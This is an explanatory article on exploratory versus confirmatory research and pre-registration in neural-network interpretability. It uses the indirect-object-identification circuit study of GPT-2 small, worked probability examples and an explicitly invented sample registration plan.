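# Exploratory and confirmatory research, and pre-registration, in interpretability

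## How interpretability studies are done, and what pre-registration means

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. Its experiments often need little time or computing power. A researcher with a small open model can notice a pattern, guess at its cause, and test the guess on the same model with the same tools, all within a few hours. This speed is part of the field's appeal, but as in older experimental sciences, there is a risk of checking a hypothesis against the results it was built to fit. The hypothesis will fit those results anyway, so the check shows very little.

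Other sciences deal with this by separating exploratory research, which searches data for patterns and produces hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis using an analysis, both fixed beforehand. Pre-registration helps keep the two apart by having researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they know the results. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should adopt the practice, and the dispute centers on how interpretability studies are actually done.

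### One study from start to finish

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes one kind of sentence. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a shop, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and researchers still use it, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In a companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, the team is unusually open about the order in which things happened.

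The team first chose a behaviour to explain. They picked this one largely because it is crisp and algorithmic, which makes it easier to explain than most. The companion post calls this "streetlight interpretability" and concedes that the task is probably not representative of how easy such work is in general. Readers of a successful explanation rarely learn how many other behaviours the researchers tried first.

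GPT-2 gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The team then chose its main measure, the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Across 100,000 sentences it was 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts the model's accuracy at 79.7%. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* (2024) looked beyond the average, running the model on about 9 million sentences built from the original templates, and found that it fails for a noticeable share of names, including Lisa. All of these are fair descriptions of the same model on much the same task, and a researcher who has seen several of them can choose which to build on.

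The researcher then examines the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. GPT-2 small computes many of these in its 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), which move information from one word's position to another's. A head's attention pattern shows which earlier words it draws on, and the team got much of its early intuition from reading these patterns. This is plainly exploratory work, because whatever the researcher notices becomes the next hypothesis.

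Many studies train a probe at this point, although Wang and colleagues relied mainly on other methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The researcher may train one at each of the 12 layers and report the layer where it works best. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list this confusion of correlation with cause as the typical pitfall of probing. Another common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to represent activations using a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. Someone then reads the texts that activate a feature and names it, again after seeing the results.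 Lan and colleagues warn that a feature named after a concept can still fail to activate on some instances of it.

To find out what a model uses, researchers remove or overwrite a component's activity and see what the model can no longer do. This is called ablation, and the simplest kind sets the activity to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's activity with its average instead. According to the companion post, in early versions of the work they averaged over sentences from the task itself, and found that ablating the heads thought to detect a repeated name had little effect. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so the average still carried the information that a name was repeated. They then took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names. They had a good reason for the change, and most researchers would probably have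 made it too, but they changed the method after seeing a result that conflicted with their hypothesis.

Activation patching is a finer intervention: the researcher copies a component's activity from one input's run into another's to see how the output changes. Take a clean sentence and a corrupted version that lacks the crucial information. The usual score for component *k* is

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run, with k's activity copied from the clean run) − F(corrupted run),

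where F is a measure such as the logit difference. A large Δ counts as evidence that *k* contributes to the behaviour. One can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions answer different questions. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activity into the corrupted run shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activity into the clean run shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. So the researcher chooses a direction, a kind of corruption and a measure, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that such variations could lead to different interpretability results.

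Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the output and charted the effects. Patching sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads and raised it for two others. Researchers decide how large an effect must be to count while looking at the chart. The team saw that the three heads attend mostly to the correct name, guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to, and called them Name Mover Heads. They then tested the guess by calculating how often a head, attending fully to a name, would put that name among the top five outputs. Each of the three did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team worked backwards in the same way to find the heads that steer the Name Movers, and then the heads that feed into those.

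When the team ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team selected the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the ablation and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four closely resembled Name Movers. The other four behaved differently, and one of them seemed to copy the wrong name. The team chose both the cut-off at eight and the shared label after seeing the results.

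The team eventually published a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. It had 26 heads in seven classes. (The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference's website counts 28, so the circuit's boundary seems to have moved between versions.) The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it was ablated. The team also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two performing alike. The circuit looked complete when they picked the heads at random or class by class. But an automated search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the whole logit difference. The team reported all three checks. If they had reported only the two favourable ones, readers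 could not have known that the third had gone badly.

### Exploring, confirming and telling them apart

Nearly all of this work is exploratory, and there is nothing wrong with that. Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that looks for the algorithms inside networks. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he divides a project into stages. In his account, researchers choose a problem, then explore it only to gain information, and only afterwards test hypotheses to convince themselves that a key one is true.

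In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) find two elements common to definitions of confirmatory research from many disciplines. First, the researcher formulates a precise, testable hypothesis in advance and designs the study around it. Second, the researcher tests the hypothesis on different data from the data that suggested it. These may be new data or held-out data, which the researcher set aside during exploration and uses only for the final test. Lange and colleagues treat exploratory and confirmatory research as ends of a continuum, and a single study may contain both.

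One experiment by Wang and colleagues is largely confirmatory. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, then repeating both names should cause errors. They wrote sentences that did this, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In control sentences with an extra mention of the other name, the figure was 0.4%. The experiment tested a real prediction on new material, but it was less clearly a severe test, meaning one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A model that tracked repeated names with quite different heads might well have failed on the same sentences, and the team grants that these sentences could have been found without knowing the circuit. The companion post says that one author thought for an hour before finding the examples. If each idea had been recorded and dated, readers could have seen whether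 other predictions had failed in that hour.

The line between exploratory and confirmatory research is easiest to blur when writing up the results. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come before them. FORRT's glossary entry *HARKing* gives the example of a researcher who analyses several subgroups, finds an effect in one, and then writes an introduction that predicts it. *The Costs of HARKing* compares the practice to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall and then paints targets around the holes. In interpretability, the backup heads could easily have been reported this way. Wang and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, but they could have opened their paper with the hypothesis that GPT-2 contains redundant heads which take over after damage, and reported the ablation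 as a test of it. The numbers would have been the same, but the evidence would have looked much stronger than it was.

HARKing concerns the hypothesis, but researchers can also adjust the analysis to suit the results. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices of data, measure and analysis that a researcher can make after seeing results. The paper compared how roughly 30 psychology articles handled reaction times that seemed too slow to be genuine. Some excluded anything above 1,000 milliseconds and others anything above 5,000, with many rules in between. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the better result. Interpretability researchers make similar choices when they decide between zero and average ablation, logit difference and probability,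 or a cut-off at eight heads and one at five. A complete set of these choices, such as a metric, an ablation type and a threshold, is called a specification.

### A worked example with 144 heads

Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small in turn and tests whether the ablation changes performance on some task. She works at the 5% level, which means that a head with no effect still has a 5% chance of looking important. Suppose also that none of the heads matters for this task. She should then expect

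144 × 0.05 = 7.2

heads to look important anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.9994,

or over 99.9%. Heads in one network do influence each other, and she would probably test them all on the same sentences, so the independence is a simplification. The average of 7.2 does not depend on it. Seven heads is also about the number that could make a plausible circuit, and somebody who studied their attention patterns for an afternoon would no doubt find something to call them.

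The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Her threshold becomes 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035. The expected number of false alarms drops from 7.2 to 0.05, and the chance of even one is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also makes heads with real but modest effects harder to detect, because an estimated effect now has to lie about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of about 2.

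The correction depends on how many tests were run. Suppose the researcher tried two kinds of ablation, three metrics and two sets of sentences, which makes 12 specifications and 1,728 tests. She reports only the specification with the clearest picture and corrects for its 144 tests, which seems proper. If the 12 analyses were independent, her chance of at least one false alarm among them would be about 45%, while her readers believe it is 5%. The analyses overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but readers cannot work it out because they do not know that the other 11 exist. She may not know how many analyses to count herself. She would have stopped at the first specification if it had given a clear picture, and it is hard to say how many to count when she would have run most of them only after a disappointing result.

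Simmons and colleagues rejected the correction as a general solution for much the same reasons. It is unclear which choices contributed to a finding and how many there were, and without a fixed rule for counting them, researchers can be flexible about the count too. Researchers can instead run and report the analysis under all defensible specifications, which is called a multiverse analysis, or choose one specification before seeing any results.

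Unlike the example, many interpretability papers use no significance tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over many sentences and looked for large effects. With enough sentences, almost any head will show some effect that chance cannot explain. In such cases, a better guide than any p-value to what counts as large can be a null model, which is a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. But unreported specifications are still a problem without p-values, because a researcher can pick the clearest of 12 charts as easily as the smallest of 12 p-values.

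### How psychology came to these ideas

The social psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term HARKing in *HARKing* (1998). He presented survey data suggesting that at least some forms of it were common and that researchers widely considered them inappropriate.

Thirteen years later Simmons and colleagues showed that undisclosed flexibility could make an impossible effect statistically significant. They played students either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental piece, asked for their dates of birth, and reported that the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). The data were real and the statistical test was legitimate, but the report mentioned only 20 of the 34 participants and two of the three songs. It also omitted that the team had asked a dozen questions and had checked for significance after about every ten participants. The team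 had adjusted for the age of each participant's father, and without that adjustment the difference was not significant (p = .33).

They also simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect and gave an imaginary researcher four common freedoms: using two outcome measures instead of one, adding ten participants per group if the first result was not significant, adjusting for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%. They mostly proposed disclosure as the remedy. Under their proposal, researchers should set the rule for ending data collection in advance and report every measure, every condition, and the results without exclusions or adjustments. Researchers could still explore if they reported it as exploration or followed it with an exact replication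 of the analysis that had worked.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported the results of repeating published psychology experiments. Lange and colleagues cite these results as evidence that many findings in psychology do not replicate, alongside similar work in genetic epidemiology and preclinical cancer research. They note that people have identified the failure to separate exploration from confirmation as one cause of this replication crisis. People still disagree about how much HARKing in particular is to blame. Pre-registration spread in psychology and the other social sciences in the years after 2015.

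### Three ways of writing down a plan

Suppose a researcher has read about the backup heads and wants to know whether they also take over in sentences about lending, since the original sentences were about giving. She predicts that ablating the three Name Movers will lower the logit difference by less than 10%. She chooses 500 new sentences and the three-name baseline for her averages.

She might write this in her own notebook. People misremember what they predicted, so if the logit difference then falls by 30%, she can check the note and see that she expected something else. The note doesn't help her readers, because they cannot see it, and if they could, they would not know when she wrote it or whether she had revised it.

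Or she might post the plan on a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which dates and archives it. This is pre-registration proper. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan. She can still change the analysis or add exploratory work, but the changes will be visible and she will have to explain them. However, nobody has checked whether the plan is any good, and hers has a flaw. Most heads in GPT-2 small do little for this task, so ablating almost any three of them would probably lower the logit difference by less than 10%. Her prediction could therefore come true even if the model had no backup heads.

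A registered report is meant to catch that. Reviewers assess the paper's question and methods, and the journal provisionally accepts it, before the results exist. The journal *Cortex* introduced the modern format in 2013. Our researcher would submit her plan first, and a reviewer might ask her to predict as well that the direct effect of the backup heads will rise when she ablates the Name Movers, and to ablate random sets of three heads for comparison. Once the journal accepts the revised plan, she runs the experiment, and a second round of review checks that she followed the plan and that her conclusions match the data. The journal publishes the paper whether the drop is 5% or 30%, even if the result is disappointing.

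The more detailed any of these plans is, the more it can prove. As Lange and colleagues point out, registrations range from a bare outline of the design to a full protocol, and readers can only check a paper against a plan that is specific enough. A plan that said only "The backup heads will matter for lending sentences" would leave all 12 specifications open. Time stamps are also weaker evidence in interpretability than in psychology. A psychologist can usually show that the participants came to the laboratory after the plan was posted. But GPT-2's weights have been public since 2019 and an ablation can take seconds, so a time stamp proves when the researcher posted her plan, but not that she hadn't already seen the results.

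## The case for registering predictions before the experiment

Some researchers want interpretability plans to be dated before the experiment, though a time stamp proves less in interpretability than in psychology. They argue that an interpretability experiment allows many defensible analyses, that researchers often choose among them after seeing results, and that readers of the finished paper cannot tell how many were tried. These points are hard to dispute. They also argue that a plan dated before the experiment lets readers tell, at least roughly, but this depends on how honest and detailed the plan is.

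### From many analyses to a dated plan

The choices in an ablation experiment multiply quickly. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision network, lists several that researchers often leave implicit. They can replace a component's activity with zero, an average, activity from another input, or an optimised value. They can measure the effect on probability, logit difference or accuracy. They can also take the replacement values from different sets of inputs. With only two such sets, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible specifications, not counting the choice of threshold.

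*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how this kind of freedom can change results in a neighbouring field, where researchers use language models as participants in behavioural experiments. Vaccaro tested for anchoring, people's tendency to pull a numerical estimate towards a number they have just seen. The study crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. On the index used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families, report human-like anchoring in all of them, and appear to have checked that the result was robust.

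Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative, and some of the spread probably reflects real differences in how much the nine models anchor, rather than arbitrary choices. The experiment also concerns model outputs, so it is not direct evidence about ablations or probes. Still, it shows how widely answers to one question can vary even when a reviewer would accept every specification.

Researchers often make choices after seeing results as a normal part of their work. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* gives a clear example. To find out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to, researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron's response is as strong as possible. The raw results are often fine, repetitive patterns that mean nothing to a human, so researchers also adjust the procedure and keep the changes that make the pictures easier to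 recognise. The essay does not object to this as exploration. But the pictures cannot test whether neurons learn features that humans can recognise, because researchers chose the procedure to make the pictures recognisable. Work on steering, which means pushing a model's activations in some direction to change its output, carries a similar risk. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) gives this reason for registering: "measure enough things and something will look like steering".

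The problem is worse when experiments are easy to repeat. Vaccaro compares kinds of research by how easy it is to make another attempt and how many defensible choices researchers have. Psychologists have many choices, but each attempt means recruiting and paying people. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments with AI agents are easy to rerun and involve many choices. The same is true of ablating heads in a small open model.

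Horton, Filippas and Manning, whom Vaccaro quotes, concluded the opposite, that there is little to gain from registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the high cost of experiments used to discourage people from searching for a specification that works, and that registration can discourage them once experiments are cheap. Vaccaro compares such experiments to systematic reviews, which researchers now commonly register even though anyone can reanalyse published studies almost for free.

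Horton and colleagues have a point, because when an experiment is easy to run and the authors release their code, readers can check the result. Vaccaro replies that released code reproduces only the analysis the authors kept, and omits the prompts, models and settings they tried and dropped. Readers who ran all the alternatives themselves would not need to know what the authors had tried. But reviewers have deadlines, and the authors already know which alternatives they tried.

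A dated plan is supposed to supply that history. If researchers register one specification and later report the same one, a reader can take the number of confirmatory tries to be one. Researchers could get around this by exploring widely and then registering whichever analysis worked, so Vaccaro's template includes questions about how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily wrong, but the reader needs to know the number. A dishonest researcher can still hide her other attempts, but she has to lie on the form to do it, whereas in an ordinary paper she can simply leave them out.

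Software could make lying harder. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), graduate students in machine learning tried out a registration protocol, and one suggested automatically logging and time-stamping what researchers do while preparing data and training models.

### What the missing number costs

Suppose a test has 80% power, meaning that a true claim passes it 80% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio compares how often true and false claims pass:

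0.80 / 0.05 = 16.

A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. If a reader thinks that about one in five claims of this kind is true, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 4 to 1, so her confidence goes from 20% to 80%.

Now suppose that the researcher ran 20 independent tests and reported the best one. A false claim passes if at least one of the 20 comes out positive, which happens with probability

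1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Even if a true claim always passed, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, and the same reader should move from 20% to only about 28%. Much smaller searches also weaken the evidence. The ratio is at most about 10 for the best of two tries and about 4.4 for the best of five.

As in the example with 144 heads, treating the tries as independent is a simplification. If all 20 tries always agreed, the ratio would stay at 16, so the real ratio for a typical search is presumably between 16 and the value under independence.

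Leaving out the number of analyses also hurts researchers who ran only one. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the author tried one analysis or 20. A true claim then passes about 90% of the time (the average of 80% and almost 100%), and a false one about 35% of the time (the average of 5% and 64%). The ratio is about 2.6, so a pass raises her confidence in the claim from 20% to 39%. If the author ran only one analysis, the ratio should be 16, but the reader uses 2.6 because the author cannot show that there was only one. This is perhaps the best practical reason to register, since a careful researcher benefits even if nobody else does it.

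The calculation does not require p-values, since "passing" can mean meeting any threshold. Vaccaro similarly argues that researchers can just as well fix an estimate, a metric or a decision threshold in advance, in response to the complaint that registration favours significance testing. The calculation also does not include the date of the plan, which matters here only as a clue to the number of tries. Some people deny that the date has any other bearing on the evidence.

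### Who asks for what

People who want more rigour in interpretability often cite one another, but their demands are less alike than this can make them seem. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on methods that build intuition, such as highlighting the "important" parts of an input, and that this had in some cases led to illusory progress. They asked for falsifiable hypotheses, which some possible result would contradict.

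Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) build on that demand in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* and ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think studies that intervene on a model tend to state more testable hypotheses than studies that only visualise it. But they find that many claims based on interventions are still hard to refute, because the same intervention can affect several behaviours at once or act differently on similar inputs.

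Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) call for severe tests in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They write that researchers should consider how likely their method is to show that a mechanism is absent if it is absent. The prediction should at least differ from what researchers would expect from an untrained model, and they should check whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same result. They should also try the method on systems whose design they know, to see whether it can reject a false explanation. A prediction can be falsifiable without providing a severe test, like the original prediction about lending sentences (a drop of less than 10%).

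Other proposals concern disclosure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that papers should state what must be true for their experiments to support their causal claims. For activation patching, these assumptions include that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is, for example by showing how it changes with the dataset, the random seed and the choice of analysis. It concedes that its framework does not stop researchers from choosing a setup that favours the explanation they prefer.

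A researcher could meet nearly all of these demands in a paper planned and written after the results came in. Registration adds the requirement that predictions be recorded before the experiment, and the most detailed proposals for it come from neighbouring fields. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for registration in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. They searched the field's main archive for papers mentioning preregistration and found four, only two of which shared a registration of their own.

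They proposed nine questions for researchers to answer before an experiment:

- What are the hypotheses or key assumptions?
- What will the researchers vary?
- What outcome do they care about?
- How will they measure it?
- Will there be one condition or several?
- Which parameter settings will they use?
- Which data will they use, and how will they split them for training and testing?
- Why these data?
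- How will they analyse the results and test the hypotheses?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote a separate list of questions for error analysis, where someone reads through a system's mistakes and sorts them into types. The questions cover which errors the researchers expect, how they will sample the outputs, how many judges will read them, and whether the categories are fixed beforehand. The same questions would suit researchers who name the features of a sparse autoencoder by reading examples, although that was not their original purpose.

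Van Miltenburg and colleagues also considered what to do when the data already exist, as they normally do in interpretability. They distinguish the datasets, the model's outputs and people's judgments of those outputs. They think researchers can typically still register a study that uses public datasets if nobody has produced the outputs or scores yet. Researchers should also say how well they know the data and how far that knowledge shaped their hypotheses. By this standard, a researcher could register a study of GPT-2 small, whose weights are public, if they had not yet run the model on the test sentences. Van Miltenburg and colleagues would exempt exploratory work from registration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a reply in the form of a dialogue, questions whether reviewers could then overrule authors who skipped registration because they considered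 their work exploratory.

Under Vaccaro's more detailed template, researchers give the exact model version, the sampling settings and the full text of every prompt, and state how they will handle refusals and malformed answers. They mark each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory and declare that data collection has not begun. If they plan to check other models or prompts, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. The plan can have stages if it includes the rules for moving between them. For instance, researchers can commit to switching to harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to at least ask authors whether they registered and, if not, why.

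Few researchers explicitly call for pre-registering interpretability work itself. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* makes the clearest call. It proposes that researchers derive a prediction from the supposed mechanism, register it before generating any test data, and test it blind on networks they have not examined. They then intervene on the mechanism with proper controls, and finally check that the claim holds under new conditions with all settings frozen. In Bugaud's demonstration on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to reach the registered thresholds. Bugaud offers the procedure as a checklist for papers submitted in the field.

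Training new networks after posting the plan largely solves the time-stamp problem, because nobody can have seen results from a network that did not yet exist. However, the framework covers claims about populations of networks, while a circuit study like Wang and colleagues' concerns a single model.

Two other works come close to calling for pre-registration. The essay on feature visualization says that anyone who wants to test whether networks learn recognisable features must specify the analysis ahead of time. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows how to use a small pilot to predict how much experimentation it would take to certify a claim about a network's mechanism. The paper says researchers could then register the claim and the predicted amount of experimentation, as in clinical trials, but does not say they must.

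### A sample registration

The plan below and its pilot results are invented. The plan continues the example of the researcher who wants to know whether the backup heads in GPT-2 small also take over in sentences about lending. It adds a probe to test a related question, whether the model keeps track of if the repeated name came first or second. A head's "direct effect" is its contribution to the logit difference that does not pass through later heads.

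| | Ablation | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | When the three Name Movers are missing, the eight published backup heads take over in lending sentences. | After layer 8, activity at the last word shows whether the repeated name came first or second, in the same form for giving and lending sentences. |
| Fresh prompts | 500 lending sentences with names and objects that the pilot did not use. A script picks them with a random number that a public service will issue the day after registration. | The same 500 sentences, half with the repeated name first. Training uses 2,000 giving sentences. |
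| Method | Replace each ablated head's activity with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Add up the direct effects of the eight backup heads before and after. | Train one linear classifier, with default settings, on layer 8 only. Measure its accuracy. |
| Controls | Ablate 100 random sets of three heads from the same layers, all outside the published circuit. | Train the same classifier on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. |
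| Predicted size | The total rises by at least 0.5, and by more than it does in at least 95 of the 100 control ablations. | Accuracy is at least 85%, and at least 15 points above the random-weight copy. |
| Refuting result | The total rises by less than 0.2, or six or more control ablations match the rise. | Accuracy is below 70%, or less than 5 points above the random-weight copy. |
| Anything in between | Inconclusive. | Inconclusive. |
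| Exclusions | Names that GPT-2 splits into several pieces. Sentences that the intact model gets wrong stay in. If the intact model's average logit difference is below 2, the test is void. | The same. |
| Pilot history | Two runs on 100 other lending sentences. Zero ablation gave a rise of 0.1 and average ablation a rise of 0.7. The plan uses average ablation. | Layers 7, 8 and 9, tried on giving sentences only, with accuracies of 84%, 93% and 90%. The plan uses the best layer. |
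| What a pass would allow | "The backup heads take over in lending sentences of this form in GPT-2 small." | "The information is present at layer 8." A pass would not show that the model uses it. |

The ablation plan improves on the earlier prediction that the logit difference would fall by less than 10%. If GPT-2 had no backup mechanism, the other heads' direct effects would stay about the same and the new prediction would fail. Readers can also learn from the pilot history that with zero ablation, the rise would have counted as a refutation, which an ordinary paper might have left out. She may have had a good reason to prefer averages, as Wang and colleagues did, but readers can now see that the result may depend on that choice.

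The random number deals with part of the time-stamp problem. When the researcher posts the plan, she cannot know which 500 sentences she will get, so she cannot have run them already. She could still have run thousands of similar ones, and the reader has to rely on the pilot history to know whether she did.

Several of the fields resemble parts of recent registrations. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* fixed its data split, layers and numerical pass marks in advance, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) wrote out three possible outcomes after a pilot but before the main run. The void condition and the last row follow *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), whose plan states what the researchers could claim under each possible outcome. A void test should count as neither a success nor a failure, which is how *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) treats predictions it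 could not score.

A reviewer might notice that the plan doesn't account for how GPT-2 rescales the combined output of its heads before it scores words. Because of this rescaling, removing three strong heads can slightly raise the measured effects of the others, even if no other head has taken over their role. Most of the random control heads are probably too weak for their removal to reveal this. The researcher could fix the problem by holding the scaling factor at its value in the intact model, and the test would still be pre-registered if she added the change as a dated amendment before running it.

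### Registering a vague prediction

A researcher can register a prediction as vague as "The backup heads will matter for lending sentences". Almost any result would support it, and she could then call her study pre-registered.

Suppose a prediction comes true 100% of the time if the backup heads take over and 90% of the time if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so a successful prediction is only weak evidence that the heads took over, even if the researcher ran one test and reported it faithfully. Registration can keep hidden tries from undermining a good test, but it cannot make a weak test stronger. To design a stronger test, researchers need to meet the demands of Leavitt and Morcos and of Vilas and colleagues, and they still need a record of how many tests they ran.

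Leavitt and Morcos state a hypothesis about ablation in versions ranging from very weak to strong. A prediction for the lending example can be strengthened in a similar way. "Ablating the Name Movers will change how other heads behave" is very weak, since changing the input to a later head nearly always changes its output. "Some heads will contribute more" is only slightly better, because with so many heads, a few will probably contribute more by chance. "These eight heads will together contribute at least 0.5 more, and random ablations will rarely do the same" specifies the heads, the direction, the size and the comparison, and could be wrong about any of them.

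A vague registration can still be useful. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* separates two reasons to register. One is to put a prediction on record, and a researcher who has only a mild hunch can honestly register it as one. The other is to fix the analysis for a confirmatory test, which requires a detailed plan. If a researcher registers only a vague prediction but claims credit for a confirmatory test, a reader who opens the plan will notice, but one who sees only the word "pre-registered" in the abstract may trust the result more than if it had not been registered.

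Editors could guard against this by asking researchers to state, when they register a study, which result would refute their hypothesis. A researcher who cannot name one does not have a confirmatory study yet and can keep exploring until she does.

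## The case for exploring first

Some researchers think that most of interpretability is still at the exploratory stage. They doubt that anyone understands neural networks well enough to list the right hypotheses, and they expect a plan written too early to commit a researcher to the wrong question. This is a strong argument for exploring early in a project. It is a much weaker argument against pre-registering the final test, and several of the people who make it do not use it for that purpose.

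### Hypotheses in the wrong terms

Interpretability has no basic unit as well established as the atom is in chemistry. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay for the AI company Anthropic, point out that people still debate whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of "features" at all. Researchers in mature fields can test one hypothesis against another because they have already narrowed down the candidates. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and testing the other explanations more carefully would not have added it to the list.

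Neel Nanda puts the same point in terms of probability. Most of it, writes Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet". A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher considers two hypotheses, A and B, equally likely, and her test comes out positive 80% of the time if A is true and 5% of the time if B is. After a positive result, her confidence in A should be

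(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%.

Now suppose she gives A and B only 20% each and leaves 60% for explanations nobody has thought of, under which the test would come out positive 40% of the time. Her confidence in A should then be

(0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.40) ≈ 39%.

The 40% is a guess, and she can't make a much better estimate without knowing what the other explanations are. If she registers the test, readers can be more confident that she ran it only once, but the 60% doesn't change. She can reduce it only by looking for other explanations.

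In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda gives an example from his own work. Before his team had its key evidence, he worked out an algorithm based on representation theory, a branch of algebra, that he felt very confident some small networks would use. Later work found that the networks were doing something else that also involved representation theory. He had made his prediction in advance, as advocates of pre-registration recommend, and it came true even though the networks weren't using the algorithm he expected.

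A researcher can also make predictions about the wrong kind of unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that researchers usually start with a favoured unit, such as the neuron, the feature or the circuit. If their method gives promising results at that level, they tend to assume that the model organises the behaviour there too. Hu and colleagues want them to treat the unit itself as a hypothesis and revisit it as evidence comes in. Neuroscientists had to reconsider the single neuron in this way, because they could still read task information from the activity of a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it.

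Sparse autoencoders provide a similar case. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual features varied between independently trained autoencoders, while the subspaces those features occupied (roughly, the sets of directions they covered together) were reproducible. Suppose a researcher had registered the prediction that one particular feature would reappear after retraining. If it didn't, she might have concluded that the model had no stable representation of the concept. She would have tested her prediction honestly and been right about the feature, but she would have missed that the subspace was stable. Hu and colleagues do not discuss registration, but their advice is compatible with it as long as a researcher can change the unit of analysis, for example from features to subspaces, between one plan and the next.

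Measures can be misleading in the same way. Olah and Jermyn describe a study of tanh regularization, a variation on the training method behind sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked very promising, and the team realised they were misleading only after inspecting the features themselves. If the team had pre-registered those statistics as their outcome, they might well have reported an improvement.

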